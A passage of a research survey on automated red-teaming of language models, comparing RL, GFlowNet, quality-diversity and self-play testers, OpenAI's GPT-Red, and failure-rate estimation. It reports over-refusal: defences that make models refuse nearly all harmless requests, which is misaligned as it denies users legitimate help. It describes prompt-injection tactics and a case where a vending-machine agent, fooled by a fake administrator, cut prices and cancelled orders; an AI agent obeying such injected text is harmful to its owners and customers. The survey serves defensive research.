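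| Tester | Diversity | Style diversity | Reply flagged as unsafe | Assigned goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | not reported |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| With novelty bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Separate goals, one attack each | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Separate goals, five attacks each | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

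Separate goals and repeated attempts clearly made the attacks more varied but moderately less successful. The 69% for the novelty bonus has a standard deviation of 42 points over three training runs, and people found its attacks very similar to one another despite their better diversity score.

However, the testers mostly ignored their goals. The list held thousands of goals, but the final tester reached the one it was given only about once in 30 attempts. In this experiment, half of the success score came from the question about the goal and half from OpenAI's general classifier for unsafe text. An attack unrelated to the goal could still earn half the points by triggering the classifier, which was much easier. Multiplying the two halves would prevent this, but it would also make successes far rarer and training slower.

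The problem disappeared in a second experiment, on prompt injection, where no general classifier exists and the question about the goal was the only measure of success. The untrained tester succeeded 2% of the time, and the trained versions 32 to 42% on goals they had not seen. Rewarding style raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 but lowered success from 42% to 35%.

This method lets the tester invent tactics, but the goals come from a model or an existing dataset. The tester won't look for harms outside those goals unless the general classifier happens to reward them.

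### Sampling in proportion to reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, has a different target from the start. Instead of maximising the average reward, it learns to produce each output x with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. If the tester can write only two prompts, a story with a reward of 0.9 and a translation with a reward of 0.8, then Z is 1.7, and the tester writes the story 53% of the time and the translation 47%.

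Lee, Kim and colleagues were the first to train a tester this way. Their reward is:

R(x) = J(x)^(1/β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

J(x) is the judge's score, averaged over several replies on a logarithmic scale, and π₀(x) is the probability of the prompt under the original language model. The constants β and γ determine how much each part counts.

An even split requires β = 1, which is rarely practical. Suppose there are also a million harmless prompts that the judge scores at 0.001 each. Leaving π₀ aside, their scores add up to 1,000, so the tester would write an attack only about once in 590 prompts. With β = 0.1, the tester would almost never write a harmless prompt, but the split between story and translation becomes 76 to 24. With β = 0.01, the split is about 130,000 to 1.

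These are the same kind of odds that a KL penalty gives. If γ is 1, the target is exactly the ideal solution under a KL penalty, with the logarithm of the judge's score as the reward. The advantage of a GFlowNet must therefore come from how it trains. For each prompt, the program reduces the loss:

( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the program learns Z during training. When the tester writes a prompt more often than its reward justifies, the loss lowers that prompt's probability, even if the attack succeeds every time. GRPO would keep raising that probability as long as the prompt did better than the rest of its group. The program also stores earlier prompts and trains on them again, so the tester can keep learning from an attack it found only once.

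This worked well on models without safety training, but success dropped sharply on models with it. Lee, Kim and colleagues blame the sparser reward and the difficulty of choosing β and γ. They give three prompts with nearly perfect scores from the judge. All three are grammatical, but the factor for ordinary-sounding text makes the reward for one of them more than 10²⁴ times as large as the reward for either of the others. A tester that wrote prompts exactly in proportion to these rewards would almost never write the other two.

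They therefore added a second stage. The program takes the prompts stored during training and keeps those above a minimum score for both success and fluency. It then trains a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally. The table shows the results against Google's small model Gemma 2B and against ten other models, to which they sent the same attacks.

| Tester | Success against Gemma 2B | Success against ten other models |
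|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for success only | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| With novelty bonus | 0% | 0% on all |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5 to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet with second stage | 85.2% | 22.9 to 77.2% |

The first tester wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt worked on only one other model. The first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second about two. A developer can repeat the second stage for a new model with little compute by rescoring the stored prompts. But the final tester no longer samples in proportion to reward. It copies the prompts stored in the first stage, so it is unlikely to produce a kind of attack missing from them.

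### Training without the total

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (*Stable-GFlowNet*, 2026) attribute much of the trouble to the learned value of Z. Suppose the tester already writes the story and the translation in the right proportions, but the program estimates Z as 0.17 instead of 1.7. The term in brackets is then −2.3 for every prompt, so each update raises the probability of whatever the tester has just written. Over many fresh samples, the effects of these updates cancel out. But if a single batch happens to contain mostly stories, the updates make stories more likely, and the tester may never recover the balance.

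Their solution is to compare prompts in pairs:

( log[π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)] )²

Z drops out because it is the same for both prompts. If the tester writes nine stories for every translation, the first logarithm is 2.20 and the second is 0.12, so the loss is about 4.3. Training then lowers the ratio of stories to translations until it reaches 9 to 8. Kwon and colleagues prove that this loss has the same ideal solution as the original one.

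A drawback of pairs is that each one combines the random errors in two rewards. The same prompt can get different replies, and the judge's score varies too. The program therefore ignores pairs whose rewards are too close. With a threshold of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, for example, it would never compare a story directly with a translation, but it could still balance them by comparing each with a prompt that scores much lower.

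The third change deals with gibberish, which the judge often scored at 0.2 or 0.3. Lee, Kim and colleagues had discouraged gibberish by multiplying the reward by the prompt's probability under the original model. Kwon and colleagues instead look only at the least likely tokens in a prompt and set the reward to zero if the average probability of those tokens is too low. Any prompt that passes keeps its full reward, however unusual it is.

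The experiments on these changes used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as both the tester and the system under test. The table counts *unique attacks*, which are groups of similar successful attacks among 1,024 attempts.

| Treatment of gibberish | Loss with learned Z | Loss with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the original model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
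| Minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Ignoring close pairs raised the number of unique attacks from 108 to 121. Changing how gibberish was treated produced a larger gain than removing Z, although Kwon and colleagues present the removal of Z as their main contribution. With the older loss, the gibberish change alone raised the number of unique attacks from 14 to 67, and switching to pairs added another 41. Much of the earlier lack of variety seems to have come from a reward that strongly favoured ordinary-sounding text.

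A GFlowNet needs no list of goals or categories, so it could find a kind of attack that nobody has named. But it assigns probability to individual prompts rather than to kinds of failure. If there are a hundred equally good ways to write the story and only one to write the translation, stories get 99% of the attempts.

### Rewarding new strategies

Other researchers try to reward differences in how attacks work. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the tester into two models. One writes a general strategy without seeing any particular request, and the other applies it to a harmful request from a benchmark. Training changes only the model that writes strategies.

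Before sending anything to the system under test, the program checks whether the strategy differs enough from earlier ones and whether the rewritten prompt still makes the original request. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty. A strategy must therefore pass the novelty check to earn the main reward, but extra novelty earns nothing more, which avoids the problem in the table of novelty weights. Liu and colleagues call this dynamic strategy pruning in the 2026 conference version.

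The tester also attacks a weakened copy of the system under test. It earns 1 point if only the weakened copy gives a harmful answer and 2 if both do, so it can learn while successes against the original system are rare.

Liu and colleagues compared Auto-RT with ordinary reinforcement learning on 16 open models. They also measured variety by defending each model against the strategies from a first round of attacks, attacking it again and recording how often the second round succeeded. This measure fits the developer's purpose better than embedding distance does.

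| System under test | Ordinary, first round | Ordinary, second round | Auto-RT, first round | Auto-RT, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32.0% | 20.1% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 3.4% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.9% | 30.2% | 44.8% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| R2D2 | 8.6% | 4.3% | 12.5% | 41.8% |

On Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, the two testers did about equally well in the first round, but only Auto-RT kept its success rate in the second, which is fairly good evidence that it had other strategies to try. The R2D2 row is harder to believe, because the success rate more than tripled after Liu and colleagues added a defence. They take this as a sign of weaknesses in that model's own defences, but results may just vary a lot from run to run. First-round rates are also somewhat inflated, because each is the average for the 100 strategies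 that did best on the same test requests.

In the prompt-injection experiments, He and colleagues turned their measure of strategies into a reward. PIPETTE applies it to each new attack, using a dictionary of the strategies that have already worked. The tester earns:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explained share)

A successful attack earns 0 from this term if the dictionary explains it completely, and 0.75 if the dictionary explains a quarter of it. A failed attack earns nothing, however original, so the tester can't collect the reward with broken text.

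PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals, keeping all the old descriptions and adding those of recent attacks that the previous version explained poorly. With a fixed dictionary, the tester could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. The old descriptions are kept because, if the program built each dictionary only from recent attacks, the tester could go back to strategies that the dictionary had dropped.

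The program describes each attack as a combination of a few dictionary entries. One entry might be pretending that the user's task is finished, and another might be disguising a new instruction as an item on a to-do list. Those two entries already largely explain an attack that does both, so it earns little reward, even if only the combination gets past a certain defence.

The tester still gets an ordinary reward for success. Adding this reward directly to the coverage reward could mask the smaller differences in coverage, so the program compares attacks within each group on each reward separately and then combines the results.

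Searching for new strategies did not reduce success. PIPETTE succeeded at least once on 70.5% of the 560 training tasks against Qwen3-4B and on 41.1% against Llama-3.1 8B. PISmith, the better of the two older testers, reached 68.8% and 27.3%. PIPETTE's higher scores for explaining unfamiliar attacks are weaker evidence of breadth, because those attacks all came from one family, which imitates chat formatting.

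Both methods can find strategies that nobody listed, though the harmful requests or injected tasks are fixed in advance. PIPETTE also can't reward a new strategy until it succeeds by chance, so the reward has to be in place before the tester narrows to a few strategies.

### An archive instead of a trained tester

*Quality-diversity search* prevents one kind of attack from crowding out another by giving each its own place. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt so far for its combination. The search repeats these steps:

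1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, along with a different cell to aim for. It favours cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, first for the category of harm and then for the style.
3. The system under test answers.
4. A judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

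The judge compares answers instead of scoring them numerically because a score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher. The search doesn't change any model's weights. If stories and translations were two of the styles, a translation that works 80% of the time would keep its cell however well stories did, because the two would never compete.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The figure was 98% for two models with weaker safety training. Starting each prompt from scratch and rewriting prompts only within their own cells both worked less well, so an attack that works in one category evidently helps produce attacks in others.

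The 92% rate covers only the 100 combinations that the researchers chose. The search has no cell for a style that nobody listed, and each cell keeps only one prompt, even if ten unrelated ones would work there. The program also treats each rewritten prompt as belonging in the cell it was meant for, without checking. One of the two judges used for the final results checked whether the answer fitted the category of harm, but neither checked the style, so a cell labelled as role play might hold something else.

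Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined a grid with reinforcement learning in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. They trained several specialised testers and rewarded each attack for matching an assigned category of harm and style. They report covering 27.6% more of the grid than the best earlier methods, including a GFlowNet. But the comparison favours their method, because the others were never rewarded for filling that grid.

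### Which results can be compared

Kwon and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they ran most of these approaches on the same small Qwen model with the same judge. They also included Jailbreak-R1, a larger tester that other researchers had trained on several models, but they didn't train it on the Qwen model. The figures are averages over three runs of 1,024 attempts.

| Method | Success rate | Unique attacks |
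|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded for success | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO and the GFlowNet had nearly the same success rate, but the GFlowNet found six times as many unique attacks. Stable-GFlowNet's lead was much smaller on models it had not trained against. On Gemma 3 4B it found 35 unique attacks, while Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1 each found 31, and results varied by about 10 from run to run. The comparison did not include Auto-RT, PIPETTE or the separate goals of Beutel and colleagues.

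Diversity figures from different studies can't fill that gap because the studies measure diversity differently. Beutel and colleagues report 0.14 for their full method, and Lee, Kim and colleagues report 0.68 for attacks on Llama 2. Both figures use cosine similarity, but with different embedding models and sets of goals. PIPETTE has a model rate explanations, and Rainbow Teaming fills cells that its designers defined.

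Even within one study, the average distance between attacks can rank testers in the wrong order. Suppose one tester writes 50 attacks of each of two kinds, with a distance of 1 between the kinds. Another writes ten attacks of each of ten kinds, with a distance of 0.5 between any two kinds. If attacks of the same kind have no distance between them, the average is 0.51 for the first tester and 0.45 for the second, so the tester with two kinds of attack is rated more diverse than the one with ten.

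Counting groups avoids this, but the count depends on how similar two attacks must be to share a group, and on the number of successes. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded about 75 times in 1,024 attempts, and each success formed its own group. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded about 948 times but produced only 134 groups, so most of its successes resembled another. With ten times as many attempts, Jailbreak-R1 might produce more groups than Stable-GFlowNet. A developer with a large budget would learn more from a graph of how each count grows than from the counts after 1,024 attempts.

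## Repairing the system and testing again

A system trained on the attacks that one tester found can still fail when a new tester tries a different attack. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers and a program's developer went through several rounds of attack and repair.

### Attack and repair in Go

An *adversarial policy* is a tester that learns to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. An early study, *Adversarial Policies* (2019), examined attacks on agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such testers against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and the testers won more than 97% of games.

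The testers won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing good Go. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

The weakness involves groups of stones that form a closed loop. KataGo's developer added positions from attacks that exploited it to the program's training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes what happened when researchers attacked the program again.

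| KataGo version | Games won by a tester trained against it | KataGo's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repairs | over 97% | superhuman settings |
| December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| May 2024, after further repairs | 56% | 65,536 visits |

A visit is one step of KataGo's search for a good move, and more visits normally make it stronger. In the last row, KataGo had sixteen times as many visits as in the row above and still lost more than half its games. The testers' lower win rates suggest that the repairs made the attack harder, but they did not remove the weakness. Both later testers were fine-tuned from an earlier one, so the attackers did not have to start from scratch after each repair. Another tester found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away stones.

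KataGo had learned Go mainly by playing against itself. Those games had not fixed its problem with loops, perhaps because strong play seldom produces them.

### Letting both sides learn

The Go researchers trained a tester against a fixed version of KataGo, and the developer repaired the program afterwards. The rounds can be much shorter in alternating training, where each side gets a few updates while the other stays frozen. In *self-play*, both sides learn from the same encounters, and a single model may take both roles. When the system under test also learns, papers usually call it the *defender*.

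Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe the contest as a zero-sum game, in which every point that one side gains is a point the other loses:

min over π_A, max over π_D: E[ r(x, y) ]

The tester's policy π_A writes the prompt x, and the defender's policy π_D writes the answer y. The reward r is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. The defender is trained to raise the average reward, and the tester is trained to lower it.

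Repairing the target system can push the tester towards new failures. In the earlier chatbot example, stories work 90% of the time and translations 80%, so a tester would earn less reward by switching to translations. If the chatbot learns to refuse all but 5% of the stories, translations will work sixteen times as often as stories. But the tester can only discover this if it still writes a translation now and then.

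The tester and the chatbot can also cycle through the same attacks. Suppose that learning to refuse translation attacks makes the chatbot vulnerable to story attacks again. The tester switches back to stories, the chatbot relearns to refuse them, and after ten rounds it is no safer than after the first. Or the tester may keep sending versions of one attack while the chatbot refuses most of them. Both reward curves would then look stable, even though neither side was training on anything new.

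One way to detect cycling is to play new versions of each side against old ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers did this while developing a tester of the same name. Later versions of the tester were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. If the tester had been cycling, it would have lost some of its old skills. In a run by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the rewards of both sides fluctuated and then settled after about 500 steps. The two sides may still have settled into a narrow exchange, since the testers tended to end up with only a few ways of framing a request.

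### What the game guarantees in theory

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at such an equilibrium answers every prompt safely. Their argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer, worth −1, to some prompt.
2. A tester that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to an average of −1. The tester at equilibrium must do at least as well, so the defender's average is already −1.
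3. A defender that refused everything would average at least 0, because a refusal is safe even if it is unhelpful.
4. The defender could therefore do better by refusing everything, so the pair was not at an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. The theorem is also weaker for a model whose answers are partly random, as a language model's usually are. Suppose the defender answers a certain prompt safely 70% of the time, for 0.5 points, and unsafely 30% of the time, for −1 point. Its average is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05. If the tester can limit the defender to an average of 0 with another prompt, it gains nothing by sending this one, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answer. The argument therefore rules out only prompts on which the defender's average is below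 zero.

The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. In Self-RedTeam, the method that Liu and colleagues built on this game, the defender gains or loses points for the harmlessness of its answer and again for refusing when it should. If both parts are worth one point, the totals are:

| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | −2 |
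| Harmless prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom row discourages the defender from refusing everything, but it gives a harmful answer to a harmless prompt the same score as an unnecessary refusal. A developer worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm in ordinary conversation would want the harmful answer to score much lower, and could do this by giving more weight to harmlessness than to correct refusals.

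### Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both tester and defender. It starts from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. As the tester, the model rewrites half of each kind, and as the defender, it answers both the rewritten and the original requests. It reasons privately before writing in either role. The tester earns extra reward for preserving a request's original intent, so the defender keeps getting harmless requests that look suspicious.

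The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. WildJailbreak and DAN are public collections of attacks. The last column gives the win rate against GPT-4o in general conversation.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that work | DAN attacks that work | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
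| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play alone | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |

Self-play protected the model against WildJailbreak attacks better than training on fixed attacks did, but it did no better against DAN when both methods included ordinary examples. The training requests and the WildJailbreak test attacks came from different parts of the same collection, so DAN is the better test of how a model handles unfamiliar attacks. Self-play alone produced the safest model but made it much worse at conversation.

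Training the defender alongside the tester also seems to have kept the tester's attacks varied. With a frozen defender, 86.3% of the attacks used one tactic, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. This differs from the co-training runs that Tava measured, where variety fell by about as much whether or not the defender learned. Self-RedTeam's testers had to rewrite thousands of different requests faithfully, which may have helped keep the attacks varied, and the tester trained against a frozen defender often failed to do so.

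During training, the share of harmless answers approached 100%. Liu and colleagues then tried X-Teaming, an attack that plans a conversation over several turns. It succeeded on 76% of 50 harmful goals against the original 14B model and on 66% after self-play, a difference of only five goals. Self-RedTeam's tester writes single prompts, so the defender had never trained against gradual persuasion.

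AdvGRPO, a method by Bullwinkel and colleagues, trains two separate models, a tester and a defender, and switches between them every ten steps. The tester first trains alone. If both start untrained, the defender dominates, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

| Tester used in training | WildJailbreak attacks that work | DAN attacks that work | Harmless but suspicious requests answered |
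|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable tester produces a more robust defender. But this defender also refused 11.2% of these harmless requests, compared with 0.8% for the original model, so part of the gain may come from refusing more requests of all kinds. The improvement on DAN was small, and they suggest the narrow range of attacks in training may be the reason.

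They also report better results than Self-RedTeam on the same 7B model, but that comparison is unreliable because they took the Self-RedTeam figures from a third study. In those figures, Self-RedTeam complies with 82.8% of the harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark and 36.6% of DAN attacks against it succeed, while Liu and colleagues report 96.0% and 22.2%.

### When the reward model fails too

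Repair normally relies on a *reward model*, which scores the language model's answers during training. If the reward model gives a high score to a harmful answer, training on the prompt that exposed the failure can make the failure more likely. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for failures in both models.

Their tester is a prompted language model and does not itself use reinforcement learning. It builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and also writes one harmful and one safe answer. A judge then scores the tested model's answer, while the reward model scores the two prepared ones. Components that led to a failure become more likely in later prompts, by a factor of up to 1.4 each time, with a cap that keeps any one of them from dominating.

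| | Reward model penalises the harmful answer | Reward model favours the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language model answers safely | no failure | repair the reward model |
| Language model answers harmfully | repair the language model | repair both |

The order of the repairs matters. ARES first retrains the reward model to prefer the safe answers, then uses it to retrain the language model. The researchers tested this on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. When they retrained it on 3,000 prompts from ARES but kept the original reward model, 86% of its answers on the HarmBench benchmark were safe. Repairing both models raised this to 91% with 2,000 examples and 95% with 4,000, so the better result did not depend on having more data.

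In a second round of testing, 4.3% of attempts exposed a failure, down from 63.5%. Liang and colleagues see this as evidence that the repair was comprehensive. But the tester drew on the same list of topics, personas, goals and tactics in both rounds, so it could find few kinds of failure in the second round that it couldn't have found in the first. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the list may miss long conversations and that ARES isn't designed to stop attacks that add meaningless strings to a prompt.

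### OpenAI's GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI applied self-play on a much larger scale with GPT-Red. The model started from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. These include the *indirect* kind described earlier, which are hidden in material that an agent reads, and *direct* ones, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

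One training step goes like this:

1. The program draws a task, a defender and a goal for the tester, such as getting the agent to leak private data.
2. It chooses the one place where the tester may write, for instance the body of an email.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
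4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the tester then earns 0.
5. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
6. The tester earns reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Both models get an update.

A harmful action thus counts as a valid failure only if the attack follows certain rules, which restrict GPT-Red much as the fairness conditions restricted the second car on the highway. The tester may change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instruction files or the way a tool works. The program may also limit the attack's length or format. In tests of forbidden content, it rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, because the answer would give an attacker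 nothing new.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the tester often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the tester had learned to adapt to its target.

The researchers compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection, with the older GPT-5.1 as the defender. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the automated tester succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

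Part of that gap comes from how GPT-Red works rather than from its training. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as a tester, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack. It did much better when it could try its attacks on the defender first, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

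A second comparison, close to the one missing from the Anvil results, better shows what training adds. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 attacked the same coding agent with the same tools on ten data-theft tasks, and each attacker made three independent runs. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Ten tasks provide little evidence about the size of the advantage, and the comparison leaves out the cost of training.

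GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine business in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and practised in a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did so partly by posing as a trusted administrator. The trial shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a real system, at least when the simulation closely matches it.

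### Whether resisting one tester means being robust

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Other tests of the same model gave very different failure rates.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| A class of direct injections that an early version of GPT-Red discovered | 4.1% |
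| GPT-Red's new indirect injections in the competition scenarios | under 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition | 0%, after a correction for one grading error |
| Difficult indirect injections and unfamiliar task types kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

The last row includes coding tasks and the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. The researchers had used the weaker half in training and left coding tasks out entirely. Some of the failures in this row may be grading errors, but the first row would still be a very poor guide to how the model performs in the last. The human attacks are reassuring in one respect, because they did not come from GPT-Red. But people wrote them for a 2025 competition and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

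The table doesn't include the kind of test used in Go, where earlier testers were fine-tuned against the repaired KataGo. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 during each attempt, but its training had ended with models up to GPT-5.5. A version trained further against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that the existing one can't. If it also failed, that would be much better evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust, though a tester that started from a different model or used a different method could still succeed.

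A low failure rate against one tester is good evidence about attackers who behave like that tester. How much it shows about other attackers depends on how similar their attacks are to the tester's. Self-RedTeam's defender had learned to give harmless answers to nearly everything its own tester wrote, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 33 of 50 goals. The failure rate also applies only to the version that the researchers tested. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a newer model in November 2026, and a developer can't assume that GPT-5.6's failure rates hold for it.

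### The cost of refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses every request would defeat every tester in this section that looks for forbidden content. Liu and colleagues found something close to this when they applied an existing defence, LLM-LAT, to Llama-3.1 8B. The defence removed nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam can cause a milder version of the same problem. The Llama model answered 93.6% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests when trained with private reasoning, but only 52.8% when trained without it.

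Including harmless requests in the repair helps limit wrongful refusals. ARES added examples of requests that models often refuse by mistake, and the repaired model wrongly refused 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 7% before the repair. Without those examples, it refused 19%, while the share of safe answers on another benchmark rose only from 97% to 99%.

Suppose a service gets 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless but suspicious-looking requests a month. At the rates reported for ARES, the repair would prevent about 59 failures and cause 300 more wrong refusals. Without the extra examples, it would cause 1,200 more. Whether either version of the repair is worthwhile depends on how bad the failures are. The added refusals would be easier to accept if the failures involved instructions for weapons than if they were rude jokes.

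Agents need a different check because an agent can resist prompt injection by ignoring everything it reads. GPT-Red's defenders therefore had to finish their original task to earn the full reward. OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusal and found its normal abilities unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures.

### Keeping the tester private

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that GPT-Red works too well to release. OpenAI says it is withholding the model to keep its malicious skills away from people who would misuse them. A repair protects only the model that receives it, so anyone still using an older model would be exposed if GPT-Red were released. It can still break nearly all the older models it trained against, and some of its attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones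 when the researchers replayed them.

This is also a reason to train the tester and the defender as separate models. Self-RedTeam's single model is cheaper to train, but a developer who releases the defender also releases a trained attacker. Liu and colleagues published their code and acknowledge that people could use the attacks against less secure models, but argue that the benefits for defence outweigh this risk. That argument is easier to accept for a method tested on small open models than for a tester as capable as GPT-Red.

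OpenAI's results are harder to check because it keeps GPT-Red private. Outsiders can't repeat the 0.05% measurement, look for kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries, or run GPT-Red on other companies' agents. OpenAI could allow some of this without releasing GPT-Red by running it on systems that outside researchers submit and giving them the successful attacks in confidence. An independent group could also train its own attacker against GPT-5.6 to test whether the model resists an attacker that had no part in its training.

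## What the failures found say about the failure rate

GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but its failure rate among ordinary users could be far higher or lower. A tester's success rate depends on the situations the tester chooses, which can be very different from those that come up in ordinary use. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a simulated car that crashed about once in 300 runs among specially trained traffic and about once in 6 million runs in ordinary traffic. They could still estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic from the runs in trained traffic, because they knew how much more often the trained traffic produced each dangerous manoeuvre than ordinary traffic did.

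### Weighting each failure

The method is called *importance sampling*. Suppose a hard situation, such as a child running out from between parked cars, makes up 1% of traffic situations. The car fails in 1% of these cases and in no others, so its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A developer who ran 1,000 random tests would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

The developer instead puts the hard situation in half of the 1,000 tests and can expect 500 × 0.01 = 5 failures. The raw rate of 0.5% is fifty times too high, because the hard situation came up fifty times as often as in traffic. Each failure should therefore count as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, where 0.01 is the situation's share of traffic and 0.5 is its share of the tests. The five failures then add up to 0.1, and 0.1 in 1,000 tests is the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need 50,000 tests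 to produce five failures.

In general:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all failed tests

N is the number of tests, P(x) is the probability of situation x in normal use, and Q(x) is its probability in the tests.

Suppose the car also fails in 1% of low-sun cases, which make up another 1% of traffic, and the tester never tries low sun. The true failure rate doubles to 2 in 10,000, but the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000. The margin of error doesn't change either, because the developer calculates it from the same 1,000 results. The formula is valid only if Q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

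A few visits to a condition are not enough for a reliable estimate. If one of the 1,000 tests has low sun, a failure in it gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.001 = 10. That test passes 99% of the time, and the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. The other 1% of the time, it fails and the estimate jumps to about 101 in 10,000, fifty times the true rate. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, but a developer who runs the tests once will nearly always get about half the true rate. A tester that has collapsed onto one kind of failure causes the same problem, and its estimate may look stable.

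A common precaution is to draw some of the tests from normal use. If half the tests are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 2, so one unexpected failure can't ruin the estimate. But those tests find low-sun failures no faster than random testing would.

### A predictor trained on weaker agents

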